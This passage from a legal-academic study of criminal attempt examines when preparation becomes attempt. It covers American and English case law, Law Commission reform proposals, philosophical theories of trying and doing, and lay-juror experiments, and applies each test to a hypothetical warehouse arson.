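Deciding to burn the warehouse, at step 1, is not an attempt under the Code. Studying the building, at step 2, is reconnoitring, which is on the Code's list, but looking at a warehouse in daylight does not strongly corroborate a plan to burn it. The case would be stronger if the person had returned several nights running to time a guard's rounds. Buying fuel and matches, at step 3, does not fit either of the list's examples about materials, because they are ordinary goods and the person is not yet near the warehouse with them. A prosecutor with a confession could argue that steps 2 and 3 together are enough, since the list is not exhaustive, but a judge who takes the corroboration requirement seriously should reject that argument.

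Step 4 is very probably an attempt. The person has entered someone else's building, presumably without permission, and collected materials for the crime at the scene. Both acts are on the Code's list, and fuel stacked for a fire strongly supports other evidence of a plan to burn the building. Liability begins several hours earlier than it probably would under the dangerous proximity test, while the person can still decide to stay at home that night.

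The Ninth Circuit might not convict at step 4, because in Harper it thought 90 minutes was too long. It would have more reason to convict at step 5, when the person moves towards the crime by returning to the warehouse with matches. Striking the match at step 6 would be enough almost anywhere. Tennessee courts found a substantial step when a man poured kerosene on and around his victim and tried to light a cigarette lighter.

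## More than merely preparatory: England since 1981

Under section 1(1) of the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person is guilty of an attempt if, intending to commit an offence, they do an act "more than merely preparatory to the commission of the offence". That wording was still in force in May 2026. The Act does not define "preparatory", and English law has no list of examples like the one in the American Model Penal Code. The difficulty lies in the word "merely", since almost everything a person does before the last act is preparatory in some way.

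The phrase came from the Law Commission, the official body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales. Its 1980 report rejected the last-act test and did not adopt a proximity test. *The King v Sean Farrell and Ciaran Maguire* (Rooney, 2025), a ruling from Northern Ireland, quotes a textbook that objects to the word "proximity" because it suggests that an offender must come near to success. Someone who tries to poison a rival with what turns out to be sugar is never near it. This mattered because, under the Act, a person can be guilty of attempting a crime that is impossible to commit. Under the new phrase, courts also look for the end of preparation rather than the beginning of the crime.

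The Law Commission dropped the word "proximity" but kept much of the idea. *Conspiracy and Attempts* (2009) describes the earlier policy as liability for people whose preparatory steps were "sufficiently proximate" to the intended offence. That policy fits badly with the American substantial step test, which a visit to inspect the scene may satisfy, and the Commission also rejected that test in 1980. The English reformers wanted liability to begin before the last act, but not as early as such a visit.

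The same Bill abolished "sus", an old offence of loitering as a suspected person. In Hansard, the official record of debates, *HC Deb 31 March 1981 vol 2 cc249-50* (1981) records the MP George Cunningham's complaint that courts had convicted people of sus for acts that could have been innocent. He welcomed the Bill but doubted that the new phrase would end the old disputes, calling it "a clean keel on which new barnacles can attach". Two weeks later, in Hansard's *HL Deb 13 April 1981 vol 419 cc779-96* (1981), a peer raised the case of someone who tries shop doors along a street, intending to steal. He thought most judges would rule that this could be an attempt.

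### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

Section 4(3) of the Act divides the question between judge and jury. The judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a jury to find that the act was more than merely preparatory, and must stop the case if there is not. If there is enough, the jury decides whether it was, as a question of fact. The majority took this view in Stonehouse, the case of the politician who faked his drowning. The Commission defended it in 1980, arguing that situations vary infinitely and the answer may depend on all the circumstances.

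By 2007 the Law Commission had changed its mind about leaving this question to the jury. Its example was a defendant who fires a rifle at someone, intending to kill, and misses. The judge must still ask the jurors whether firing the rifle went beyond mere preparation, although only one answer makes sense. Glanville Williams remarked that this allows them "a perverse or stupid verdict of acquittal". The more practical problem is that jurors in borderline cases get almost no guidance on what to consider, so two juries can reach different verdicts on the same facts.

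Because of this division, when the Court of Appeal upholds a conviction, it normally decides only that a jury was entitled to find an attempt, and another jury could acquit on similar facts. The court sets a firmer limit when it rules that there was no case for the jury. The English cases are therefore a better guide to which acts come too early to be an attempt than to which acts are enough.

### From a greyhound track to a school lavatory

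Gullefer bet £18 on a greyhound race, then climbed onto the fence in front of the dogs and waved his arms to distract them. He hoped the stewards would declare "no race" so that he could reclaim his stake. A jury convicted him of attempted theft, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, in a decision reported in 1990, because he had not yet asked the bookmaker for any money.

Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, described the Act as "a midway course". He said that Stephen's "series of acts" begins when the defendant "embarks upon the crime proper". The Act did not require the defendant to have done the last act, as some lawyers thought Eagleton had, or to have reached a point from which he could not retreat. Lord Lane's test is nearly circular, because a court has to know what belongs to the crime proper before it can tell whether someone has embarked on it.

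In Jones, also reported in 1990, the defendant bought a shotgun, shortened it, loaded it, put on a disguise and went to a school where he expected to find his victim. He got into the victim's car and pointed the gun at him, but the victim disarmed him. The defence argued that the defendant still had to remove the safety catch, put his finger on the trigger and pull it. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for attempted murder. Lord Justice Taylor regarded everything up to his arrival at the school as preparation, but held that a jury could find an attempt once he was in the car and pointing the gun.

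The next year, the same court quashed a conviction for attempted robbery in *Regina v Campbell*. Campbell had ridden his motorcycle to a place near a post office, carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note, and police arrested him as he walked up to the door. He had not even reached the place where he could commit the robbery. Lord Justice Watkins said that "a number of acts remained undone", since Campbell would have had to go in, reach the counter and threaten whoever was behind it.

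Attorney General's Reference No 1 of 1992 concerned attempted rape. The Attorney General can ask the Court of Appeal to clarify the law after an acquittal, without affecting the acquittal. The defendant had dragged a woman to a shed, lowered his trousers and assaulted her, but there was no evidence that he had tried to penetrate her. The court held that a jury could convict without such evidence. In 2003 it took a similar view of a man who had followed a woman from a bus stop, seized her and forced her against a fence. According to LCCSA's *R v Chris Dagnall (2003)*, a summary by an association of London solicitors, he had convinced her that he was going to rape her and overcome her resistance, which was ample evidence of an attempt.

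The most criticised decision is Geddes (1996). Geddes entered a school where he had no right to be, carrying a rucksack that contained a large kitchen knife, rope and masking tape, and apparently took up a position in a lavatory cubicle. The prosecution argued that he was waiting to seize a boy, and a jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment. The Court of Appeal accepted that his intention was clear but quashed the conviction because he had not approached or spoken to any pupil.

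Lord Bingham, then Lord Chief Justice, suggested two questions for such cases. Had the defendant moved from planning and preparation to carrying out the plan? And had he done something that showed he was actually trying to commit the offence, or had he only equipped himself and got into position? The court thought Geddes had only got into position.

### Why a padlock was enough and a post office door was not

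A year later, in Tosti (1997), the Court of Appeal upheld convictions for attempted burglary. Two men had driven to a barn at night with cutting equipment, hidden it in a hedge and gone to examine the padlock on the door. They ran off when they realised somebody was watching.

Lord Bingham's questions do not obviously explain why Tosti was guilty and Campbell was not, because if either man was still getting ready, it was arguably Tosti. Tosti had only looked at a padlock, and still had to fetch the equipment from the hedge, cut through the lock and go in. Campbell had everything he needed with him and only had to open the door of a public building, walk to the counter and make his threat.

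A more convincing explanation is that burglary and robbery are different crimes. A person commits burglary as soon as they enter a building as a trespasser intending to steal, so only the locked door separated Tosti from the completed offence. Robbery requires theft with force or the threat of it, and the people Campbell meant to threaten were on the other side of the door. Boyle and Boyle (1987) fits this explanation. According to a student handout by Exam Papers Practice, the defendants were standing by a door with a broken lock and hinge, and the Court of Appeal upheld their convictions for attempted burglary.

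So the two questions can be made to fit both cases, but only after a court has worked out what conduct the target offence requires. The result can therefore depend on which offence the prosecutor charges. Someone who walks into a post office to rob it arguably enters as a trespasser, because customers' permission to enter does not extend to robbers. On that view, Campbell was one step from burglary when the police arrested him, and a charge of attempted burglary might have succeeded, although the danger to the staff was the same whichever offence was charged.

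### The proposal to split attempt in two

In a consultation paper of October 2007, the Law Commission argued that decisions like Geddes had made the law too narrow. It blamed the name of the offence, because "attempting" ordinarily means trying, and judges seemed to have concluded that anyone who was not yet trying could not be guilty. The Commission thought Parliament had meant to cover some earlier conduct as well.

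The Commission illustrated the problem with a man who creeps up behind his victim and takes his hands out of his pockets to strangle him, but a police officer seizes his hands. It said a court that followed Geddes would have to acquit the man of attempted murder. This is a harsh reading of Geddes. A man who reaches for a victim's neck seems to be carrying out his plan as much as Jones was when he pointed the shotgun, and Geddes did not overrule Jones.

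The Commission proposed replacing attempt with two offences. A narrower offence of attempt would cover only people who had reached the last act. "Criminal preparation" would cover those who had not got that far but whose conduct was already part of carrying out the plan. Earlier preparation would remain lawful, so someone who bought a knife to use in a murder several days later would be guilty of neither offence. The two offences would carry the same maximum penalty, and a list of examples would show courts what criminal preparation included.

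The advantage was a more accurate label for conduct like that of Geddes, who had prepared to imprison someone but had not tried to. He could have been labelled as guilty of criminal preparation. But the clear new boundary would have separated two crimes with the same maximum sentence. The Law Commission conceded that the boundary between guilt and innocence would remain as unclear as before, apart from any help the examples gave.

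Most of those who replied were against the scheme. The Council of Her Majesty's Circuit Judges (2008) agreed that the law needed reconsidering but, like the Crown Prosecution Service and the Criminal Bar Association, did not want two offences. Two police organisations supported the idea. The legal scholar C. M. V. Clarkson feared that lawyers would produce a mass of cases on the difference between the two offences. He also thought "criminal preparation" could lead to convictions for conduct Parliament had never meant to punish, because if judges had read "attempt" too narrowly on account of its ordinary meaning, they might well read "preparation" too broadly for the same reason.

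Another critic, J. Rogers, thought the proposal too timid. He suggested basing attempt on how close the defendant came to success, and creating a much broader offence of preparation for people with a settled intention to commit a crime. That offence would require an act that contributed to the crime and confirmed the intention. The Commission replied that this would need a special definition of intention, and that it had not set out to rewrite the whole law.

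The Commission was most persuaded by the objection that the existing Act mostly worked. Courts had usually read it broadly, and Parliament could deal with the exceptions one at a time. After Geddes, for example, Parliament had made it a crime to trespass with intent to commit a sexual offence. A more recent British proposal would take the same approach to preparing mass killings. In 2009 the Commission abandoned the two offences and the list of examples and recommended leaving section 1(1) as it was.

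The Commission also gave up a proposal to let the judge alone decide whether the alleged conduct was enough, as judges do in New Zealand. It had argued that drawing the line involves policy questions, such as when the police need to be able to step in, which jurors are not well placed to judge. Most respondents to this question agreed. The Criminal Bar Association objected that juries already decide similar questions, such as whether an injury counts as "grievous bodily harm". The Commission answered that a jury that finds an injury less serious can usually convict of a lesser offence, whereas a defendant whose acts were merely preparatory may have committed no crime at all. That is a good reason to want consistent decisions, but the Commission did not think it had enough support to proceed. Some smaller recommendations survived, including one on conditional intentions. The government accepted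 these but will not implement them, according to the project page for the Law Commission's *Conspiracy and Attempts*.

The Commission ended by suggesting that the test's vagueness might be useful, because courts could draw the line earlier for more serious crimes. In 1897, Holmes had said much the same about attempted poisoning. Geddes is evidence against this view, since kidnapping a schoolboy is a very serious crime and the court still drew the line late.

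### Part of the execution of the plan

The courts were more receptive to the Commission's account of the law than lawyers were to its proposals. In LCCSA's *Christopher John Moore v Director of Public Prosecutions (2010)*, the Divisional Court said that the conduct must be close enough to the final act for a court, using common sense, to regard it as part of the execution of the defendant's plan. The wording about executing the plan is almost identical to the consultation paper's. The remark was not necessary to the decision, so it did not bind later courts, but the Court of Appeal used a very similar formula in MS, a child abduction case, in 2021.

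This formula improves on "the crime proper" because it directs attention to what the defendant had planned. But it also requires closeness to the final act, which brings back the proximity requirement that the drafters had tried to abandon, again with no measure of how close is close enough. In MS, the defence argued that a person with a family connection to a child could not have attempted to take the child abroad while still far from the port. The Court of Appeal answered that no single factor works for every offence. It said that distance may be critical in a planned shooting or robbery but matters less in an abduction by a parent, which may begin with the journey.

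Sadeer (2018) shows how the test depends on what the defendant intended. Sadeer stood trial for raping a teenage girl, but she could not identify him as one of the people involved. Prosecutors then added a charge of attempted rape based on what happened afterwards. She said he had sat on the bed, exposed himself and asked her for oral sex, and that she had refused and been sick. The jury convicted him of attempted rape. According to Crimeline's *Sadeer* (2018), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because there was not enough evidence that his acts were more than merely preparatory, or that he meant to continue without her consent. He had asked her, had not used force, and later drove her home.

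These two reasons are hard to separate, because exposing himself could have been the start of the rape if he had been about to force her, but not if he would have accepted a refusal. The trial judge had also failed to tell the jurors that they could believe everything the girl said and still find that there was no attempt, a question that section 4(3) leaves to them.

English judges have not settled how far a defendant's known intention may affect whether his conduct is more than merely preparatory. In Geddes, the Court of Appeal did not consider the defendant's intention when it classified his acts. Card and Molloy (2018), in *Card, Cross & Jones Criminal Law*, think juries and magistrates may take it into account, relying on the reasoning in Johnston, the New Zealand case of the man on the lawn. They are probably right, because a test that refers to "execution of the plan" could hardly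 be applied without considering intention.

### A lit fuse at Stormont

Northern Ireland has used the same wording since 1983. Its courts have applied the test to two planned killings. Judges there can try terrorist cases without a jury, so their reasons are easier to examine.

On 24 November 2006, Michael Stone went to Parliament Buildings at Stormont in Belfast, where politicians were due to nominate leaders for a new government shared between unionists and Irish republicans. According to *The Queen v Michael Anthony Stone* (Morgan, 2011), he had an imitation gun, three knives, an axe, a garrotte and several homemade explosive devices. He forced his way through the revolving door, lit a fuse on a bag of explosives and kicked the bag into the foyer. Security guards overpowered him, and the bag did not explode. Stone told the police that he had meant the bag as a diversion and had planned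 to go on to the debating chamber, throw in nail bombs and cut the throats of the republican politicians Gerry Adams and Martin McGuinness. At his trial he claimed that the incident was performance art. The judge did not believe him, convicted him of two attempted murders and sentenced him to sixteen years.

Stone appealed, relying partly on Geddes. He had still been more than 40 metres from the chamber and had not seen either man. Morgan, the Lord Chief Justice of Northern Ireland, rejected the idea that Geddes had created a last-act test. He held that lighting the fuse was part of carrying out the plan to kill, and therefore more than merely preparatory. He did not decide whether Stone had already done enough before lighting it.

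This is hard to reconcile with Gullefer, which Morgan summarised without explaining the difference. Both men created a disturbance to make the intended crime possible. If lighting a fuse to distract the guards was part of carrying out a murder, waving at greyhounds could have been part of carrying out a theft. The difference may be that Gullefer had to wait for the stewards to cancel the race, while Stone was already armed and meant to use the confusion at once. The gravity of murder may also have influenced the result, although Morgan did not rely on it.

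### A bomb that nobody had armed

Early on 18 June 2015, a police officer, Maria Young, looked outside and saw someone crouching by the driver's side of her husband's car. She banged on the window and the man ran away, leaving behind a bomb designed to go under a car. A judge convicted Sean McVeigh of attempted murder in 2019. Prosecutors later charged Sean Farrell and Ciaran Maguire as his accomplices, and their lawyers argued that there had been no attempt for them to assist.

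The bomb was lying on the ground. An army expert said that someone still had to attach it to the car, operate a "safe to arm" switch, set a timer and turn on the arming switch. The defence argued that McVeigh had not got as far as Jones, because attaching the bomb would have been like taking out the gun, and arming it like pointing the gun at the victim.

In July 2025, Rooney rejected the argument. He pointed out that Jones, too, had three things left to do. Planning the attack and transporting the bomb were merely preparatory, but McVeigh had begun to carry out the murder when he got out of the vehicle with the bomb, "and particularly when he was crouched" under the Youngs' car. Rooney decided only that there could have been an attempt, not that Farrell and Maguire had taken part in it.

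The conclusion is convincing for the moment when McVeigh was under the car, because he was where he meant to leave the bomb and could soon have finished if nobody had seen him. It is less convincing for when he got out of the vehicle, because walking up a drive with a bomb is much like walking up to a post office with an imitation gun, as Campbell did. Rooney did not need to choose between the two moments, but he said that some English decisions, including Geddes, seemed narrow and were arguably inconsistent with more recent ones. A trial judge in Belfast cannot overrule those decisions, so an English defendant can still rely on Campbell and Geddes.

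### The warehouse arson under the 1981 Act

Studying the warehouse (step 2) and buying fuel and matches (step 3) are merely preparatory, even if the person confesses to the whole plan. Step 3 may still be a separate offence, because the Criminal Damage Act 1971 makes it a crime to possess anything intending to use it to damage another person's property.

Step 4, stacking the fuel, is the hardest to classify. In Litholetovs (2002), which Rooney discusses, a man poured petrol over somebody's door. His lawyers argued that there could be no attempted arson until he took a step towards lighting it, such as taking out his cigarette lighter. The Court of Appeal disagreed and upheld his conviction. A prosecutor could argue that stacking fuel inside a warehouse is no different. But the person stacking it intends to leave and come back at night, and the formula in Moore requires the act to be close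 to the final one. A court would probably regard the stacking as mere preparation, particularly if the fuel is still in its cans.

At step 5, much depends on where the police make the arrest. If they stop the person outside the warehouse door, the defence can rely on Campbell. If they find the person beside the pile with matches in hand, the case is closer to McVeigh's, and a judge would very likely leave it to the jury. By step 6, with the match alight, the person has gone further than Litholetovs did, and a judge would be very unlikely to stop the case.

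## Philosophical accounts of preparing, trying and doing, 1996 to 2014

Lord Lane looked for the moment when a defendant "embarks upon the crime proper", Lord Diplock said Stonehouse had crossed his Rubicon, and American courts look for a substantial step. Paul (2014), in *Embarking on a Crime*, objects that such phrases are metaphors, and that the Model Penal Code adds a list of examples but no unifying principle. Philosophers have proposed several principles since the 1990s. They disagree because they start from different ideas of what an attempt is: a failed attack, an effort guided by an intention, or a crime begun but not finished. A few writers conclude that hardly anything before the last act deserves punishment as an attempt.

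### An attempt as an attack that fails

Antony Duff defended an objectivist theory of attempt in a 1996 book and has revised it since. His *Criminalizing Endangerment* distinguishes attacking people from endangering them. Firing a gun near someone may endanger them, but it is an attack only if the shooter means to do harm. An attacker who hurts nobody has failed, whereas a reckless person may be relieved that nobody was hurt. Attackers don't have to hate their victims. A contract killer may feel nothing, but still acts against the victim's interests.

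Duff sees an attempt as a failed attack. The attacker must be in the process of attacking, through actions that "engage appropriately with the world", so forming an intention to harm someone is not enough, and neither is preparing to act on it. This fits the case of Robinson, the jeweller who staged a robbery but had not yet done anything to his insurers.

Duff, in *Guiding Commitments and Criminal Liability for Attempts*, compares a crime to a painting. After a few brush strokes nobody can see what the picture will be, and a person who is only getting the brushes ready has not started it. Duff thinks the wrong becomes more serious as the crime takes shape, and his reason is political. A liberal state should respect privacy and freedom, so its criminal law should focus on what people do in the world they share with others, and much less on their plans and characters. Unlike Holmes, he denies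 that the wrong becomes more serious because success becomes more likely.

The appeal to action in the shared world explains why the law should wait, but not for how long, because a person who buys fuel is also acting in that world. Duff accepts that no set of conditions will sharply separate preparation from attempt, and he is content with the English courts' phrases about embarking on a crime.

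### Trying as conduct that an intention guides

Gideon Yaffe begins *Criminal Attempts* with a father who tells his daughter that she will get no ice cream if she jumps on the sofa. She charges at it, and he catches her before she jumps. She could point out that he had banned jumping, not trying to jump, but she would still deserve to lose the ice cream. The idea behind this, which Yaffe calls the Transfer Principle, is that if the state may rightly make some conduct a crime, it may also punish attempts at it.

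Subjectivists and objectivists both treat an act such as lighting a match as innocent in itself, then look for what makes it criminal. Subjectivists point to the intention to burn down a house, and objectivists point to the risk that the house will burn. Yaffe thinks the natural description of the act is already "trying to burn down a house", which the law forbade when it forbade burning houses down.

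The principle is useful only if we know what counts as trying, and Yaffe rejects two ordinary meanings of the word. The first is that people try to do whatever they would in fact have done by succeeding. A traveller who reaches for someone else's suitcase because it looks like his own and carries his name tag would then have tried to steal. The second is that people try to do only what they aim to bring about. A courier who carries white powder across a border for money, certain that it is cocaine but just as happy to carry talcum powder, would then not be trying to smuggle cocaine.

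Yaffe gets the right answer in both cases by treating an intention as a set of commitments. Someone who intends to go running at nine may not care about the hour, but cannot sensibly call off the run because it is nine. Nor can they excuse breaking a promise to phone someone at nine by saying they would have been happy to run at eight. Similarly, the courier's intention commits him to carrying cocaine, although he does not care what the powder is, but the traveller's intention does not commit him to taking another person's suitcase. On Yaffe's view, a person tries to commit a crime when their intention commits them to every element of the crime and guides their conduct.

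An intention can cause conduct without guiding it. Someone who decides to climb a staircase may announce the decision and take the first step. The intention causes both, but only the step would lead to the top if all went well. In his 2010 book *Attempts*, Yaffe turned this into a test, the completion counterfactual. Let t1 be the time of the conduct and t2 a later time by which the crime should have happened. The counterfactual is that D would commit the crime if D had the ability and opportunity to do so from t1 to t2, did not slip, and did not change their mind until after t2. A slip, or "execution failure", means bungling something one can normally do, as when a golfer misses a short putt.

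Yaffe thinks the courts' various tests are ways of finding evidence that an intention was guiding the defendant. He reads even Holmes's dangerous proximity test as asking whether the crime lacked only ability, opportunity and a steady purpose. This seems to leave out much of what Holmes cared about. Mandujano took money for heroin that he could not find. If he meant to supply it, the completion counterfactual was probably true of him, because it assumes that he has the opportunity, even though a sale was not at all close.

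Yaffe's theory works better for cases involving hired killers. He argues that asking someone to cause a result, such as a death, can be an attempt to cause it, but asking someone to perform an act is not an attempt to perform it oneself. He therefore agrees with the California decision against Decker, who paid a supposed killer, and avoids New York's odd result in *Lendof-Gonzalez*.

### The robber who ate more cereal

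The completion counterfactual can be true at the beginning of a plan, because it assumes that nothing will go wrong. In Yaffe's own example, Jones thinks he is too weak to rob a bank, so he eats an extra bowl of cereal one morning to build up his strength. If he keeps his ability and opportunity, and neither slips nor changes his mind, he will rob the bank. It seems to follow that he is already attempting the robbery when he eats the cereal.

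Duff extends the example to an earlier stage of the plan. His robber, who plans to hold up a shop, has to go out to buy the cereal, but his shoes are in a wardrobe and the door is jammed. On Yaffe's theory, he is already trying to rob the shop as he tugs at the door. Duff thinks that anyone who told an onlooker this would be saying something false, even if they went on to explain the whole plan.

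Yaffe replies that committing a crime is different from being guilty of it in court. Jones may have committed an attempt, but a court should not convict him. So many other intentions could explain eating a bowl of cereal that there would always be a reasonable doubt about whether he did it as part of a plan to rob the bank. According to Yaffe, the law requires conduct because conduct is indispensable evidence of trying.

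Paul thinks this concedes too much. Most people would say that Jones has not yet done anything that deserves punishment, not just that prosecutors will struggle to prove his guilt. She adds that proof might be available, since Jones could confess. Yaffe's reply also makes guilt depend on how Jones organises his thoughts. Jones is attempting robbery if he acts on a single intention to eat cereal in order to rob the bank, but not if the bank plan leads him to form a separate intention just to eat more cereal and he acts on that.

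The most damaging of these objections is that a defendant might confess. Yaffe could answer that the conduct must supply the evidence, which is roughly how Duff reads him. But his account would then share a problem with Salmond's unequivocality test, under which a reliable confession was disregarded in the car battery case.

### From trying to doing

Paul accepts most of Yaffe's account of trying, but thinks the law should not use trying as its test for attempt. As soon as a person is trying to do something, they have tried, however little progress they have made. By contrast, a person can be doing something without ever having done it. A pedestrian hit by a car halfway across the road was crossing it, although he never got across. What people are trying to do depends on the intention that moves them, while what they are doing also depends on the world.

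Her rule is that a person has attempted a crime once it is correct to say that they are doing it. Brown is not yet poisoning his great-aunt when he crosses the street to buy rat poison for her, but he is when he puts it in her omelette, even if she never eats it. Similarly, a burglar struggling with a lock is breaking in, even if he will never manage to open it. This supports the convictions of Tosti and his companion, who had got as far as examining a padlock.

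Some philosophers of action argue that a bank robbery is already under way when a man buys a ski mask for it, because he can explain the purchase by saying "I'm robbing a bank tomorrow". Paul relies on a stricter use of the same words. If the man died that night, hardly anyone would say that he had started robbing the bank.

She then proposes that an act is merely preparatory if the person does it partly because they believe they do not yet have the circumstances, means or ability to be doing the crime at will. Jones eats cereal because he thinks he is too weak, and Brown crosses the street because he has no poison. The belief need not be true, so Jones is still only preparing even if he was strong enough all along.

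Under this test, several of the Model Penal Code's examples of a substantial step look like preparation. A robber searches for his victim because he cannot rob someone he has not found, and a burglar studies a building because he does not yet know how to get in. Paul cites the Code's list in support of her view, since it concerns the places, victims and tools that crimes require. But if finding those things comes before the crime, her principle fits *Rizzo* and *Campbell* better than it fits the Code. Slow poisoning is awkward for the last-act test, but her principle covers it because a person who gives the first of ten doses is already poisoning the victim.

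Paul's account has a serious drawback in other cases. She suggests that rape arguably does not begin until penetration, so an attacker whom police stop before then would only have been preparing. She does not want the police to wait, and would create separate offences of preparing for rape and for terrorism. The English courts convicted defendants of attempted rape in such cases without a new offence, which suggests that they were using a broader idea than hers of when a crime begins.

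Paul also holds that nobody can be doing something when an essential part of it is missing. Carole Hargis and her lover put a non-venomous tarantula in her husband's blackberry pie, so on this view they were not poisoning him. A person who buys goods wrongly believing they are stolen might also go free, as might the man in *Henehan*, who went to meet a child who did not exist. Paul accepts that such people may be as blameworthy as those who got their facts right. She thinks the law can tolerate their luck because its purpose is to prohibit harmful kinds of action, not to punish everyone who deserves it. Legislatures in England and New York have rejected this position and allow such people to be convicted of attempt.

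### Plans in the head and plans half carried out

Yaffe also uses evidence to avoid punishing people for thought alone. His definition of trying can cover a person who plans a crime entirely in their head, because an intention can guide thinking as well as movement. But he says that only an act in the public world that serves the plan can supply the necessary evidence.

Brink (2013), in *First Acts, Last Acts, and Abandonment*, doubts that lack of evidence is the only reason to leave someone alone who has only planned a crime. Brain scans may one day show reliably that a person has worked out a detailed plan. Brink also takes an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which a truthful blogger reports all his criminal planning as he does it. The posts are public acts and good evidence, but they are not steps in the crime. If lack of evidence were the only reason to leave the blogger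 alone, his posts would remove that reason.

Brink then asks why punishing a mental plan would be so terrible. A state that punished beliefs, desires and fantasies would be alarming, but a plan to commit a crime is none of these. Brink finds it hard to see why the law should care whether someone plans a robbery in their head or on paper. Duff also finds little difference in blame between the two, but his theory gives him a reason to punish neither, since even a written plan, if kept private, has barely affected the world other people live in.

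Brink holds that purely mental planning can be an attempt, but usually a very incomplete one. He pictures a plan as a decision tree, a branching series of points at which the person must think or act, ending in the last act. How complete an attempt is depends on how many points the person has passed, how many remain, and how important they are. Someone with five trivial steps left may therefore be much closer to finishing than someone with two momentous ones. In unusual cases, planning alone could take a person most of the way, if they had settled everything in advance and only one or two steps remained.

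Brink thinks blame and punishment would ideally rise as the attempt became more complete. But courts have to decide whether or not there was an attempt, so someone must choose a point on the scale. Any choice is somewhat arbitrary, and he regards it as a practical compromise. If he is right, the two-century search for the point where preparation becomes attempt was partly a search for something that does not exist, though courts would still need good reasons to prefer one compromise to another.

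The scale also affects people who turn back. Yaffe treats them as having already committed an attempt, so they can get a lighter sentence for a change of heart but never an acquittal. Brink discusses a suicide bomber who gives up as she nears her target because she sees the children she would kill. He would make abandonment a defence that weakens as the plan advances, and he thinks it is wrong to offer only a lighter sentence to someone who repents just after the first step. Paul agrees that people need a chance to turn back before they have committed a crime, since otherwise they have less reason to stop.

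Brink's picture is attractive as an account of blame, but he concedes that it is partly metaphorical. He gives no method for deciding how important each step is, though much depends on those judgments. In a case like *Wilcox*, a judge could call the last mile to the post office trivial or decisive, and the decision tree would fit either answer.

### Two arguments for waiting

Alexander and Ferzan (2012), in *Risk and Inchoate Crimes*, argue that people do not deserve punishment for unfinished crimes. Someone who intends to commit a crime later can still change their mind. All intentions about the future are also conditional. A man waiting with a rifle may mean to shoot only if his rival comes out alone, and may not know what he would do otherwise. Nobody can know in advance which circumstances would make the act more or less blameworthy. Some people also waver for weeks while others decide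 in a moment, which makes it hard to say how much blame an intention deserves. *Mens Rea and Inchoate Crimes* adds that a person at this stage believes there is still time to stop, so their state of mind differs from that of someone who has finished.

Lippke, in *Attempts and Renunciations*, sets out the rule that an attempt begins only when the person has set off what they believe to be an uncontrollable chain of events leading to the harm. Before that point, Alexander and Ferzan would allow charges for creating a risk, but not for attempt. In *Danger*, they also propose restricting the liberty of dangerous people directly, and compare this with self-defence, which allows force against an aggressor before the blow lands.

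Lippke tests Alexander and Ferzan's rule with a businessman who buys a rifle, learns to use it and lies in the weeds near his rival's house. When the rival steps onto the porch, the businessman picks up his rifle and leaves. Under the rule, he has not attempted murder. The same would be true if the police had seized him as he took aim, even if nothing else would have stopped him. Lippke would put a "buffer zone" around serious harms, inside which a person is liable for attempt but can escape punishment by showing that they gave up for the right sort of reason. Some people who would have turned back won't be able to prove it, and he accepts that as a moral drawback. He also asks whether preventive detention would differ much from prison, and whether it could last indefinitely for someone who refused to renounce the plan.

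Alexander and Ferzan are right that after an arrest nobody can be sure what the person would have done. But the person may already have done wrong. Aiming a loaded rifle at somebody is a serious wrong whether or not the shot would have followed. Since Alexander and Ferzan would allow a charge of risk creation, part of their disagreement with Lippke is about what to call the offence and how long the sentence should be.

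Hasnas has a different reason for waiting, his distrust of the state. People can protect themselves against burglars with alarms, guns or guards, but they cannot lawfully resist officials who abuse their powers. He therefore thinks a liberal society should worry more about wrongful prosecution than about crime. His requirement of public alarm draws on the legal scholar Thomas Weigend, who found that older offences such as vagabondage, going armed and lying in wait all punished conduct that frightened the public. Hasnas adds that the alarm must match the crime. A stranger in the bushes causes alarm as a trespasser or stalker, so his presence there is not attempted murder.

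He admits that some dangerous people would go free, and calls this "a bargain". Like the unequivocality test, his proposal depends on who the observer is. Many white citizens of Atmore in 1951 might well have found McQuirter's walk alarming because they feared the crime that prosecutors charged.

### Where each account places the arson

The philosophers do not apply their theories to the warehouse arson, so these answers are estimates.

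| Account | When the arson becomes an attempt |
| --- | --- |
| Yaffe | Step 2, though a court might lack good enough evidence until step 4 |
| Duff | Probably step 5, once the person is back beside the fuel |
| Paul | Step 6, or just before it |
| Brink | By degrees from the planning onwards |
| Hasnas | Step 4 if the pile would make an onlooker fear a fire, otherwise step 6 |
| Alexander and Ferzan | Step 7 |

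Step 4, stacking the fuel, is as hard for Paul as it was for the courts. She allows that a cook sitting on the couch while the oven heats is already baking a cake. Stacking fuel might be like mixing the batter, which most people would call part of baking, or like buying the flour, which they would not. Her test is whether the person stacks the fuel because they believe they cannot yet be burning the warehouse at will. But a court can apply that test only if it already knows whether stacking fuel is part of burning a warehouse down. Lord Lane's "crime proper" was circular in much the same way, and Paul concedes that her account will not sort every borderline case. Here, the long wait suggests that the burning has not begun, since if someone telephoned the person at home that afternoon and asked what they were doing, "burning down a warehouse" would be false.

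Alexander and Ferzan's rule resembles the old last-act test, but the two can give different results. A person who leaves a slow-burning candle in the fuel at step 4 and goes home has already performed the last act. Under Alexander and Ferzan's rule, a person who is sure they could go back and blow out the candle has arguably not yet lost control. The attempt would begin later in the evening, when they believe it is too late to get back, even if they are asleep at that moment.

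## How lay people apply the tests: experiments of 1998 and 2019

Philosophers often support an account of attempt by saying what most people would think, as Paul does when she denies that a man who eats extra cereal before a bank robbery deserves punishment. Lay opinion also matters in practice, because jurors decide many attempt cases. Some researchers have asked lay people how much punishment someone deserves for getting part of the way through a crime. Others have given them a legal test and asked whether the person is guilty under it.

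### From the gun shop to the car park

Robinson, a law professor, and Darley, a psychologist, asked people about punishment in *Objectivist vs. Subjectivist Views of Criminality* (1998). They gave 14 short stories to 27 students and 21 residents of a New Jersey town who were eligible for jury service. In most of the stories, a man called John wants to kill the prosecutor who convicted his father of tax evasion.

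For each story, respondents could choose no criminal liability, liability without punishment, or a sentence on a scale from 1 (a day in prison) to 11 (death). The points between included one year (5), three years (6), seven years (7), fifteen years (8), thirty years (9) and life (10). Because the gaps between sentences widen as the scale rises, an average rating gives only a rough idea of the sentence.

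| What John did | Average rating | Rough sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shot the prosecutor dead | 10.10 | Life |
| Shot at him and missed | 8.38 | 15 to 30 years |
| Shot a dummy that police had put in his car | 7.94 | About 15 years |
| Took aim, but a guard seized the gun | 7.33 | 7 to 15 years |
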